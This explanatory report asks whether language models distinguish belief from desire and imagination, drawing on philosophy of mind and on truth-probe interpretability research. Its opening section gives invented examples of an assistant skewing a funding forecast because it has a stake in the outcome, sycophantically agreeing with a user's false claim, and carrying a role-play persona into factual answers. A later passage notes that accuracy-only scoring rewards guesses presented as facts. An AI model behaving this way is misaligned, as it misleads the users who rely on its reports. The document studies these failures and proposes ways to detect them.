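# Do language models keep what is believed separate from what is wanted or imagined?

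## Belief, desire and imagination, and how a language model works

Belief, desire and imagination are attitudes that a person can take towards the same content. For example, a driver can believe that a bridge is open, want it to be open, or imagine that it is. Philosophers call the content (here, that the bridge is open) a proposition, and the attitudes towards it propositional attitudes. Content and attitude vary independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), what one person doubts or hopes, another may fear, believe or intend.

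Someone who believes a bridge is open relies on it, so she takes the river road without looking up a detour and tells her sister to expect her by noon. If she finds a barrier across the ramp, she is surprised and stops believing the bridge is open. Someone who only wants the bridge open may ring the highways office to complain, and she still wants it open after seeing the barrier. Someone who imagines the bridge open, perhaps for a story set in the town, can work out what would follow, such as lorries in the old streets and an idle ferryman, without acting as if the bridge were open.

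Imagining and believing are hard to tell apart by the reasoning alone. Kind's *Philosophical Perspectives on Imagination in the Western Tradition* observes that a person who believes she is playing tennis against Serena Williams will infer that the ball is going to come hard, and a person who imagines the same match will imagine the ball coming hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) describes a similar finding by the psychologist Alan Leslie, from an experiment in which children held a pretend tea party with empty cups. When one cup tipped over, the children treated it as empty and the others as full, just as they would have with real tea. But people usually don't apply what they infer in imagination to the real world, so no child at such a party expects the table to be wet. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler calls this separation "quarantining" and its failures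 "contagion". For example, someone who has imagined a monster in the closet may hesitate before opening the door.

So people do not keep the attitudes perfectly separate either. A few philosophers hold that belief and imagination are two ends of a continuum, but most disagree. Shen-yi Liao and Tyler Doggett, for example, reply that borderline cases are a poor reason to abandon a distinction that explains so much else. Philosophers also dispute whether supposing something for the sake of argument is a kind of imagining. Here it counts as one, because both involve considering something without being committed to its truth.

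Belief and desire also work together to produce action. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. If she lacked either the belief or the desire, she would stay where she is. Because action depends on both, it is hard to infer either one from what a person does. A driver heading for the bridge may believe it is open, or may believe it is closed and want to photograph the repairs.

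A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can produce the sentence "the bridge is open" as a report, as the object of a wish, or as a line in a story. Does anything in the model distinguish these uses, apart from the surrounding words? The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why the answer matters for safety. A system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, though the content is the same. A researcher who finds only that the concept of war is active inside the system can't tell whether the war is something it believes or a goal it has.

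A failure to keep the attitudes apart, so that the model processes what is wanted or imagined as if it were believed, is a blurring of the attitudes. Blurring might explain three behaviours, which some invented cases illustrate:

- An assistant with the job of getting a project funded puts the project's chance of success at 80 per cent. Given the same figures and no stake in the outcome, it says 50.
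- A user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The assistant, which would otherwise have answered Canberra, agrees.
- A user asks the assistant to play a medieval physician, ends the game, and then asks in earnest what causes fever. The answer is an excess of yellow bile.

Each case also has more ordinary explanations. The forecast may copy the tone of funding applications in the training text, the agreement may be a trained habit of politeness, and the model may still be answering as the physician because it did not detect that the game had ended. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how a model works.

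### From text to activations

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are words, parts of words, numerals and punctuation marks. Given "The cat sat on the", a model assigns a probability to "mat", "banana" and every other token in its vocabulary. It computes p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the probability of the token in position i given all the tokens before it. To write a paragraph, the software around the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

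Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how the model gets from its input to a prediction. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers. At first, the list for "open" carries information only about that word. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token's list draw on that token and the ones before it, and a further step refines the result. The model computes its prediction from the last layer. The numbers it computes at each layer and each token are its activations. They last only as long as the computation that produces them, whereas the weights, the numbers that fix how the model computes, stay the same from one conversation to the next.

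Chalmers relates this to an older distinction between standing and active attitudes. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and sometimes actively judges that it is. In a neural network, the standing attitude would lie in the weights and the active one in the activations.

Attention reaches back to earlier words but not forward to later ones, so word order affects where a model can mark a statement as fiction. In the sentence "In the novel, the bridge is open", the activations at "open" can carry the information that this is a novel. They cannot in "The bridge is open, or so the novel has it", because "novel" comes after "open". If the model marks the second sentence as fiction at all, the mark has to appear in the activations at later tokens, so a researcher who looks only at "open" will miss it.

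Researchers usually examine a model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts one property, such as whether a statement is true. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study of a small model trained only on lists of Othello moves. Probes recovered the board position from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

### Base models, post-training and personas

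Developers train a language model in two phases. In the first, they give the model the opening of an existing text, compare its predictions with what follows, and adjust its weights to make the real continuation more probable. For example, when given "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", the model learns to assign a higher probability to "way". Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text to produce a base model, which is trained only to predict text.

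A base model is a poor assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, for example, since lists of questions are common in text. In post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the weights so that the Assistant's turns come closer to what they prefer, often using ratings from people or other models. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that both phases of training push the model towards plausible or pleasant continuations, with no direct pressure to represent the truth. That is a little too strong for post-training, in which developers do reward accurate answers. But they can reward accuracy only as far as the raters can judge it, and the reward depends on the answers, not on the activations that produce them.

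The way answers are scored can also make a model's assertions a less reliable sign of what it believes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a test of factual questions. One declined to answer 52 per cent of the questions, got 26 per cent wrong and got 22 per cent right. The other declined only 1 per cent and got 75 per cent wrong, but it got slightly more right, at 24 per cent. Scoring that counts only correct answers favours guessing, so a model trained under it may state a guess as if it were fact.

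According to one influential account, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), post-training mainly changes a character. The paper starts from the fact that a model has to keep track of the people in a story to predict it well. Marks and colleagues gave a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue it sensibly, the model has to work with what Linda believes and what David wants. A persona is a character like these that the model speaks as, and post-training refines one persona, the Assistant. The account explains some odd slips. For example, a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer, which is how a human shopkeeper might talk.

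Some evidence for personas also comes from inside the model. Anthropic's work on the *assistant axis* treated personas as positions in the space of activations. In all three models tested, the direction that most separated the personas ran from Assistant-like roles such as consultant and analyst to characters such as ghost and hermit. Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how complete the persona account is. It leaves open whether the model has goals of its own behind the character.

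They conclude that it is risky to ascribe beliefs and goals to the model as a whole, but sensible to ascribe them to a character in a text that the model generates, just as a reader may sensibly discuss what David wanted. Users, however, usually ask about the world. If the Assistant states that the bridge is open, it matters whether the model has registered anything about the bridge, or only about what such a character would say.

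### Why the question is hard for a predictor

A base model learns from text that includes traffic reports, letters full of wishes, lies, advertisements and novels. "The bridge is open" may occur in all of them, and the training goal does not distinguish between these uses. OpenAI points out that statements in the training text are not labeled true or false, and that the model sees only examples of fluent language. Training rewards a correct prediction equally whether the predicted text is a lie or a fact.

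*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a base model will generally make errors even if every sentence in its training text is valid. The proof uses the model as a classifier that counts a sentence as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, provided that the possible errors far outnumber the valid sentences and the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated. The classifier does well where text follows a pattern, as in spelling, so errors there are rare. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, one should expect the base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Some false statements therefore come from a lack of information,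 and can be explained without supposing that the model confuses belief with desire or imagination.

Even without labels, texts contain clues about what kind they are. Novels have chapter headings and dialogue, and traffic reports have times and road numbers. A model that uses these clues will predict text better than one that ignores them, so training indirectly favors sorting texts by kind and by author.

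Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the part about authors in a toy world. He imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. Type A believes one set of propositions, type B believes a different set, and type O believes everything in both, contradictions included. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small network on them without author labels. Of the articles the trained network produced, 31 per cent were consistent with a type A author, 33 per cent with type B, and the remaining 36 per cent only with type O. A simple linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for type A articles, the network produced type A propositions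 89 per cent of the time.

So a network trained only to predict learned to encode who was "speaking", and that encoding affected the text it produced. Andreas thinks the network itself had no beliefs, since its articles freely contradicted one another. He extends the point to real models, arguing that when the training text comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any given proposition.

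The extension to real language models is less secure than the experiment. In the toy world, nothing made A's propositions truer than B's, so a record of the truth would not have helped the network. Real authors share a world, and people who have driven over the same bridge tend to agree about it, while people who are lying or making things up disagree in many different ways. A model might therefore predict text better if it kept a record of what honest, well-informed people agree on. Whether real models do this is an empirical question.

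Desire adds a further difficulty. Andreas describes an author as someone who forms an intention from beliefs and desires, then writes. The model receives only the writing. "The bridge is open" could come from someone who believes it and wants to help, or from someone who believes the opposite and wants to send a rival the wrong way. Only the context can distinguish the two cases. Engineers can give a simpler machine, such as a robot, separate components for its map and its goals, but Andreas notes that these may be much harder to disentangle in a single large network.

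### "Belief" and "desire" as working terms

This report uses "belief" and "desire" as working terms for states of a language model. A belief is a state that should match how things are and change when evidence goes against it. A desire is a state that persists when the world does not match it and pushes towards changing the world. Neither term assumes that the model is conscious. *Deflating Deflationism (2025)* similarly argues that everyday practice gives some reason, though one that could be overturned, to ascribe undemanding states such as belief and desire to language models, while ascribing consciousness calls for much more caution.

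In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says a system has a quasi-belief that the bridge is open if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes the bridge is open. He defines quasi-desire the same way. Some philosophers hold that being interpretable in this way is all there is to believing. Chalmers uses their definition without claiming that it captures real belief, so the term leaves open whether a model really believes anything. He concedes that it takes little to have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, has them about the layout of the flat, and it quasi-desires to cover the floor.

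In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, the software engineer Benjamin Congdon (2025) argues that quasi-beliefs are too easy to attribute for the concept to be of much use. A model told to act as a villain inverts its quasi-beliefs, and he thinks that something a single prompt can overturn is a prediction tied to its context and hardly a psychological state. He prefers to speak of models as "predicting" and "steering". His objection works against inferring a model's beliefs from one conversation. But an actor's lines also change with the script, and nobody infers that the actor has changed her mind. Congdon's example shows that the model's answers changed, but not whether anything underneath them changed too, which is the question in dispute when a role seems to carry over into judgments of fact.

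In 2024, Goldstein and Levinstein found strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they called the evidence on stable dispositions to act inconclusive. Desires are evident mainly in such dispositions, so "desire" needs more experimental support than "belief" does before it can explain anything.

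## What would show that a model keeps the three apart

A test needs an observable difference between belief, desire and imagination. Philosophers usually begin with direction of fit, an idea they trace to a story in section 32 of Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. If the man's list has "butter" on it but he buys margarine, Anscombe places the mistake in what he did, and he would hardly correct it by changing the word on his list to "margarine" (quoted at length in Frost, *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, 2012). If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

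A belief is like the detective's list, and a desire is like the shopper's. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that when the list and the basket disagree, the detective changes his list, while the shopper has to go back to the shop. Anscombe was writing about intentions and orders, and later philosophers extended the idea to desires.

The story is about where a mistake lies, which is hard to observe in a machine. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith turned it into a claim about what beliefs and desires tend to do. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception that not p, while a desire that p tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to bring p about. For example, someone who sees a barrier across the ramp tends to stop believing that the bridge is open but still wish it were.

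Lloyd Humberstone (1992) located the difference in the standards that people hold their own states to. On his view, someone who believes that p also has a background intention not to believe it if it is false. Someone who wants p has a background intention that p should come about, given that she wants it. Frost gives Humberstone's notation, in which B stands for believing, W for wanting, and the slash for "given that":

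- belief: Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)
- desire: Intend(p / Wp)

### Objections to direction of fit

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that Smith's version is either circular or false. An experienced driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles ahead but still believes that the road is dry. The perception would make her give up that belief only if she took it to be accurate, and taking it to be accurate is itself a belief. Smith therefore needs the notion of belief to say what a belief is.

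They also describe people whose beliefs and desires fail Smith's test. Fred sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it will stay dry. No appearance could shake Jim's conviction that 2 + 2 = 4. Sue roots for the 49ers until they start losing, then roots for another team. The test implies that Fred and Jim have no beliefs on these matters and that Sue never wanted the 49ers to win.

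The circularity matters more to a philosopher who wants a definition than to an experimenter, who can check separately whether a model took a piece of evidence to be accurate before asking why its answer did not change. The case of Fred and Jim is a more practical warning that persistence alone is poor evidence of desire. A model that keeps answering "4" while a user insists on "5" is not showing a wish for the answer to be 4.

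Frost finds a gap in Smith's account. Smith gives belief one disposition, to lapse on contrary evidence, but he gives desire two, to persist despite such evidence and to push towards action. His account therefore allows a state that lapses on contrary evidence and also pushes directly towards action. Philosophers call such a state a "besire" and disagree about whether anyone could have one. Whether or not people can, nobody designed a language model's internal states to have only Smith's combinations of dispositions, so an experimenter should test separately whether a state persists despite contrary evidence and whether it pushes the model towards action.

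Humberstone's version has more serious problems. A smoker who is trying to quit can want a cigarette without intending to get one. Frost adds that intention has the same direction of fit as desire, so the account explains belief and desire using something much like desire. Applying it to a language model would also require researchers to find an intention about a belief before they could say the model had the belief, which seems backwards.

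Frost's broader complaint is that the two directions are not mirror images. Any belief can be assessed as true or false, but a desire may lead to no action that can be assessed. Anscombe also describes a man who wants to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase to call correct or mistaken. Frost concludes that direction of fit is a hopeless idea. Sobel and Copp are milder, and think it may be only a metaphor and that beliefs and desires probably differ in a range of roles, including their roles in inference. They also reject accounts on which the two states differ only in how they ought to behave. If beliefs ought to track the world and desires need not, some difference in what the states are or do must explain why. Gregory (2012), in *Changing Direction on Direction of Fit*, objects to both Smith's and Humberstone's accounts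 but still defends a normative one. Sobel and Copp's suggestion that the states differ in a range of roles is the one to use for testing models, and it means that no single test will be decisive.

David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that desire cannot be a kind of belief for an agent who follows standard decision theory. His argument addresses a different worry, that wanting the bridge to be open might just be believing that its being open would be good. In a simplified example, let A be the proposition that the bridge is open and G the proposition that its being open would be good, and suppose that the strength of the agent's desire for A always equals her probability for G. She gives A and G a probability of 1/2 each and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. Her desire for A is therefore 1/2. Then she learns that at least one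 of A and G is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false and raises the other three to 1/3 each, so her probability for G rises to 2/3. But how much she wants A depends on how good things are in the cases where A is true, and the news rules out none of those. Her desire therefore stays at 1/2 and no longer equals her probability for G, so the two cannot be the same state.

Huw Price replied in *Defending Desire-as-Belief* (1989) that desire should match the probability of G given A, which stays at 1/2 in the example. Lewis's argument therefore defeats only the simplest way of reducing desire to belief. Some researchers hold a related view of artificial agents, that preferences are a kind of expectation. The example still suggests testing a model with news that should change a belief but not a desire, or the reverse.

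### Where imagining belongs

Neither of Smith's two descriptions fits imagining. A child at a pretend tea party can see that her cup is empty and go on imagining that it is full. Her imagining survives the contrary perception, as a desire would, but it does not move her to fill the cup. She has not made a mistake either, so neither the imagining nor the world has to change. Humberstone's version can at least distinguish imagining from belief, because the child has no background intention to stop imagining a full cup if the cup is empty, but this describes imagining only by what it lacks.

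Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, thinks that philosophers have conflated a state's direction of fit with the conditions under which it should be revised. Assuming and fantasizing seem to have the same direction of fit as belief, because they represent things as being a certain way, but nobody has to revise a fantasy because it is false. Archer proposes to separate the two and to determine direction of fit by inference. Someone who attends a fantasy convention as Harry Potter can reason that he is Harry Potter, that if he is Harry Potter then Voldemort killed his parents, and that Voldemort therefore killed his parents. The inference is valid although he believes neither the first premise nor the conclusion. A desire cannot serve as a premise in this way. Nothing follows about where Professor Smith is from the command "Shut the office door!" and the premise that he is away if the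 door is shut.

Inference therefore separates desire from belief and imagining, but not belief from imagining. A model should reason correctly from "the bridge is open" inside a story whether or not it believes the bridge is open, so correct reasoning there tells a researcher nothing about the model's belief.

J. David Velleman argues that belief differs from other states that represent things as being a certain way because it aims at truth. As Frost explains the view, mental mechanisms that track the truth regulate what a person believes, but they do not regulate fantasies in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* adds that people can decide to imagine or assume something whether or not they take it to be true, but it seems they cannot decide to believe something in that way. This difference is easy to test in a model. An instruction to suppose that the bridge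 is open should be enough to get the model to suppose it, but not to change what it treats as true, because the instruction carries no evidence about the bridge.

In *A cognitive theory of pretense*, Nichols and Stich propose that the human mind keeps pretence separate from belief by holding it in its own workspace, the Possible World Box. A representation in this box can have the same content as a belief, so "the cup is full" can be either a pretence or a belief, depending on where the mind holds it.

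A mind could also manage without a separate box by adding a label to the content of an ordinary belief, as in "in this game, the cup is full". Either arrangement would keep the game apart from the facts, unless something imagined ended up among the beliefs or a belief lost its label. A language model could use either arrangement or a different one, so failing to find a box inside a model would not show that the model confuses stories with facts.

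People do not keep the three perfectly apart either, as Tamar Gendler's cases of contagion illustrate. In *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti draw on experiments in which people form beliefs from fiction, and argue that such beliefs are a problem for the view that belief by its nature aims at truth. It is reasonable to judge models by the standard we apply to people. Being frightened by a film does not show that a person has no distinction between belief and imagination, and an occasional lapse would not show that about a model. What matters is how often such lapses happen and what they are about.

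Not every belief that comes from a novel is a leak. A reader who learns from a historical novel that ferries crossed the river in 1890 may be sensibly relying on the author's research.

### What makes a representation belief-like

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four requirements for a representation inside a model to count as a belief. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

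Accuracy means the representation is mostly right on settled questions whose answers the model should have learned. The standard is truth rather than reasonableness because truth is easier to check, and because true beliefs would help to explain why models perform so well. Coherence means the representation is logically consistent and stays the same when a sentence is paraphrased. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should be just as consistent for longer sentences built from these. Uniformity means one method of reading the representation works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers. Use means the model draws on the representation to produce its output. To check this, an experimenter can alter the representation and see whether the model's judgments get worse.

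Meeting one requirement is not enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone and got good results, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Coherence alone is also weak evidence, because many properties besides truth are coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of being true at some particular possible world.

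The four requirements do not include a contrast between attitudes such as believing and imagining. A representation of whatever the current text treats as true could therefore do well on all four. It would be accurate on plain factual sentences, where what the text treats as true is true. It could be coherent, since most texts are, and it could work the same way for cities and for numbers. The model would use it constantly, because it has to track what a text treats as true in order to continue it. Yet the representation would mark "the bridge is open" the same way in a traffic report and in a novel. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how a model's beliefs should change over a conversation, which matters because a leak is a failure over time.

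The obvious fix is to add separation as a fifth requirement. The reading for a proposition should not change merely because someone wants the proposition to be true, supposes that it is, or puts it in a story. If the reading does change during the story, it should return to its earlier value when the story ends.

Friedman and Duede (2026) find a similar gap in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They use Michael Bratman's notion of acceptance, which means treating something as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A cautious treasurer may draw up the budget as if a grant will not arrive, though she thinks it probably will. Acceptances guide action, are fairly coherent and appear in many domains, so they too would meet most of the requirements for belief. Unlike beliefs, they vary with the context and the stakes. If the grant became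 a small part of her budget, the treasurer might stop planning around its absence, even though her evidence had not changed.

Friedman and Duede conclude that current probes are too coarse to tell belief from acceptance, and that researchers need to watch behaviour across many settings. They are right about a probe run once on a list of plain sentences, but a researcher can vary the evidence and the stakes and read the probe each time. Any action depends on a desire as well as a belief, so it seems best to collect both probe readings and behaviour.

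A more basic doubt is whether anything in a model could be a belief. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) grants for the sake of argument that models represent the world, but questions whether those representations are supposed to be true. A false belief is defective, but someone whoImagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake if they are not one. The internal states of a base model serve to predict text, so if a false but simpler picture of the world predicted the text better, a base model with that picture would not be defective. By this argument, its states are not beliefs, even if they are often true.

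Hofweber and colleagues think post-training may change this, because when raters reward truthful answers, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for. They concede that this is difficult because raters reward answers they believe to be true, even if those answers are false.

Herrmann and Levinstein would resist an earlier step in the argument. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but humans still came to track the truth, at least in some domains, because doing so was useful. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. The disagreement is over whether a belief must have truth as its standard or only has to track it well. No experiment settles that directly, but if Sobel and Copp are right that a difference in standards must rest on a difference in what states do, then experimenters are right to measure how a state responds to evidence.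 The argument also gives a reason to compare a base model with the assistant that developers made from it, by running the same tests on both.

Hofweber and colleagues offer a way to measure how strongly a model believes something, using its answers. One asks the model whether p is the case and adds up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing ("yes", "indeed" and so on). This sum is as(p). The corresponding sum for ways of disagreeing is ds(p). The model's credence, or strength of belief, is then

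cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.45 to agreeing with p, 0.05 to disagreeing and 0.50 to evasive replies. The formula sensibly ignores the evasive replies, so the model's credence in p is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. This measures what the model is disposed to say, and the formula's inventors accept that it will not work for a model that lies. Researchers need other evidence to find out whether the model treats p as true.

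### Four tests

One test is how a state responds to evidence. If the model believes that the bridge is open, a credible notice of closure should make it less confident of that. If it wants the bridge to be open, it should still want that after the notice, but no longer believe that the want is satisfied. If the bridge is open only in a story, the notice should not change the story. As the driver on the hot road shows, the experimenter also has to check that the model found the notice credible, for example by asking about something else in it, such as when the repairs end. The experimenter can also vary the source. An engineer's report should change a belief more than a stranger's guess does, and a bare instruction should hardly change it at all.

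Action is harder to use as evidence, because belief and desire produce it together. An experimenter can separate them by holding one fixed and changing the other. Friedman and Duede discuss Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's condition on desire, which is that a system that wants something is disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. An experimenter can therefore change the model's information about means and watch whether it finds a new way to the same end. If an agent arranging a delivery learns that the river road is blocked and switches to the hill road, that is some evidence that it wants the parcel delivered and was not just disposed to choose the river road.

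*Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026) describes an unresolved dispute over whether imaginings can motivate action as beliefs do. Velleman, Gendler and others take pretence to show that they sometimes can, while their opponents hold that belief's role in motivation is unique. A child who pretends to be an elephant acts like one without believing she is one, so what a model does inside a game is weak evidence about what it believes. Its actions outside the game are more informative. After a story in which the bridge is open, one can ask the model to plan a real delivery and see which road it picks. Repeating this with an urgent parcel and an unimportant one would help separate belief from acceptance, because only acceptance should depend on how serious a wrong choice would be.

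Inference works in a similar way. Inside the story, the model should draw conclusions from the open bridge, including unstated ones, such as that the ferryman has lost his customers. The informative cases are earnest questions, asked outside the story, whose answers depend on the bridge but which don't mention it, such as "How long should I allow for the drive to my sister's?" A model may have learned to answer correctly when asked directly whether the bridge is open, and still use the story's premise when working out the journey.

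The remaining test is to end the frame and ask the question again in the same conversation, where the model can still attend to the story. A fresh conversation would not test for leaks, because the weights are the same as before the game and, unless the software carries notes over, nothing from the game remains. The user has to end the frame clearly, and the experimenter has to confirm that the model registered this, because if the model is still playing the game, an answer drawn from the story is not a leak.

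### Four explanations of one answer

A model fails this last test if it still gives the frame's answer after the frame has ended. Blurring is one possible explanation. The model may instead have changed only what it says, perhaps from politeness, while still treating the claim as false. It may have taken something said during the game as evidence and updated on it in the ordinary way. Or it may still be speaking as the character, in which case the answer is part of a whole persona. The table lists what to expect in each case.

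| Explanation | Truth score inside the frame | Truth score after the frame ends | If the user withdraws the supposed evidence | Claims nobody mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real blurring | Rises along with the answer | Stays up, and the model reasons from the claim as fact | Changes little, since evidence did not cause the rise | Change only if they follow from the claim |
| Changed speech over unchanged belief | Stays low | Stays low, even if the answer is still wrong | Stays low | Do not change |
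| Ordinary updating on evidence | Rises more for a reliable source | Stays up, as it should | Falls back | Change only if the evidence bears on them |
| Changed persona | Follows what the character would think | Stays up until the usual persona returns | Depends on the character | Shift together towards the character's views |

Persistence after the frame ends appears in three of the four rows, although it looks like the clearest sign of a leak. In the case of updating, it is not a fault.

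An invented example shows how the rows can differ. A conversation opens with a notice from the highways office saying that the bridge is shut until June. The user asks the model to play a tour guide who badly wants the bridge open because her coach route crosses it. The user, playing a passenger, says he drove over it this morning, and the model, as the guide, tells the coach that the bridge is open. The user then ends the game and asks whether the bridge is really open. The model answers that it is, and the formula above gives its credence as 0.9.

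That figure is the same whichever explanation is correct, so the experimenter also takes calibrated truth scores, which are probe readings rescaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After the game, she tells the model that the passenger's remark was made up. Later, she tells it to answer as its usual Assistant. She also scores the claim that a ghost walks in the castle, which nobody has mentioned but a tour guide might well make. All the scores here are invented.

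| Explanation | Before the game | During it | After it | Remark withdrawn | Usual persona restored | Ghost claim, after the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real blurring | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Changed speech | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary updating | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Changed persona | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

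Changed speech is the easiest to recognise, because the score doesn't change. Updating is recognisable because the score drops from 0.70 to 0.15 when the user withdraws the remark. Blurring and a changed persona look almost alike until the experimenter checks whether the model has also started believing in ghosts. A model that is still playing the tour guide has reason to, but one that has only confused a single imagined claim with a fact does not.

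The scores depend on what the probe measures. If it tracks whatever the current text treats as true, the score will rise during any game the model plays competently, and the 0.80 in the top row will mean very little. Readings taken after the game are more reliable, but even then the probe might be detecting what the model is about to say. A low score on a falsehood that the model is about to assert under instruction would be evidence against this.

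The tour guide combines a wish with a pretence, so either could be responsible for a high score after the game. The experimenter could run the game again with a guide who owns the ferry and wants the bridge shut, keeping the passenger's remark and the guide's announcement the same. If the score after the game were 0.75 for the coach guide and 0.30 for the ferry owner, the difference would come from what the guide wanted, since the evidence was the same. That could still be the persona's wishful thinking, which the experimenter could again check by using the ghost claim and returning to the usual Assistant.

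Real results are likely to be mixed. If the score fell from 0.75 to 0.40 when the user withdrew the remark, updating would account for part of the rise, but the experimenter would still have to explain why the score had not gone back to 0.10.

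## Reading from a model's activations what it treats as true

The truth scores in the tour guide example were invented. To get real ones, a researcher has to train a probe, and several choices in that process affect what the probe measures.

### Training a probe

Researchers start with statements that are indisputably true or false, half of each. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, made most of theirs from tables of facts. For example, the row for hydrogen gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and swapping in the number from another row gives the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Because the true and false statements share their wording, a probe can't separate them by a feature such as length. The statements should also be about facts the model has probably learned, since it can hardly treat a claim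 about a village as true or false if the village wasn't in its training data.

The natural place to read the activations is the end of the sentence, because a token's activations can draw only on that token and those before it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, checked this on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. They prompted the model to judge whether the statement that Chicago is in Canada is true. They then ran the same prompt with Toronto, a true statement, and copied activations from that run into the Chicago run, one token and layer at a time. Copying pushed the verdict towards "TRUE" at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and just before the verdict. The activations at the city's name probably encode only which city it is, and those just before the verdict encode the answer the model is about to give. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained their probes on the activations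 at the statement's full stop. For answers to questions, the best position can be elsewhere. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found the signal concentrated in the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Canberra" in a long sentence about Australia.

Researchers usually choose which layer to probe by trying many and keeping the one that works best on a separate set of statements. It tends to be in the middle, but results can be sensitive to the choice. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained probes on plain sentences and applied them to sentences inside a chat. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe at layer 56 scored 0.92, while probes at layers 24 to 30 were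 at chance.

There are two common ways to fit the probe. Logistic regression looks for the weighted sum of activations that best separates true from false. The difference-of-means method averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Either way, the result is a truth direction, and a statement's raw score is how far its activations lie along it. Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose the model also encodes how famous a city is, along a line that is not at right angles to truth. Logistic regression will tilt its direction to cancel the effect of fame, which sorts the training statements better but means the direction no longer points along truth. If famous cities are equally common among the true and the false statements, fame cancels out in the difference of means, which still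 points along truth.

The researcher then tests the probe on topics it was not trained on and on sentences containing "not". If the probe works for cities but fails for companies, it has probably learned something specific to cities rather than what the model treats as true in general.

### From raw readings to truth scores

Raw scores have no natural unit, so Sturgeon and colleagues convert them to calibrated truth scores. If r is a statement's raw score, and r_F and r_T are the averages for false and true statements, then

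calibrated truth score = (r − r_F) / (r_T − r_F).

In a simplified example with two activations per token instead of thousands, true statements average (3, 1) and false ones average (1, 0). The difference of means is (2, 1), so a raw score is twice the first number plus the second. The average true statement scores 7 and the average false one scores 2. If "The bridge is open" has activations (1.5, 1), its raw score is 4 and its calibrated score is (4 − 2) / (7 − 2), or 0.4.

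Now suppose that putting a statement into a chat adds 3 to every raw score. The bridge statement's raw score rises to 7, and the averages for true and false statements rise to 10 and 5. Its calibrated score is still (7 − 5) / 5 = 0.4, whereas using the old averages would make it look as true as the average true statement. Chat formatting does shift raw scores in practice, so Sturgeon and colleagues report differences between calibrated scores instead of using raw ones.

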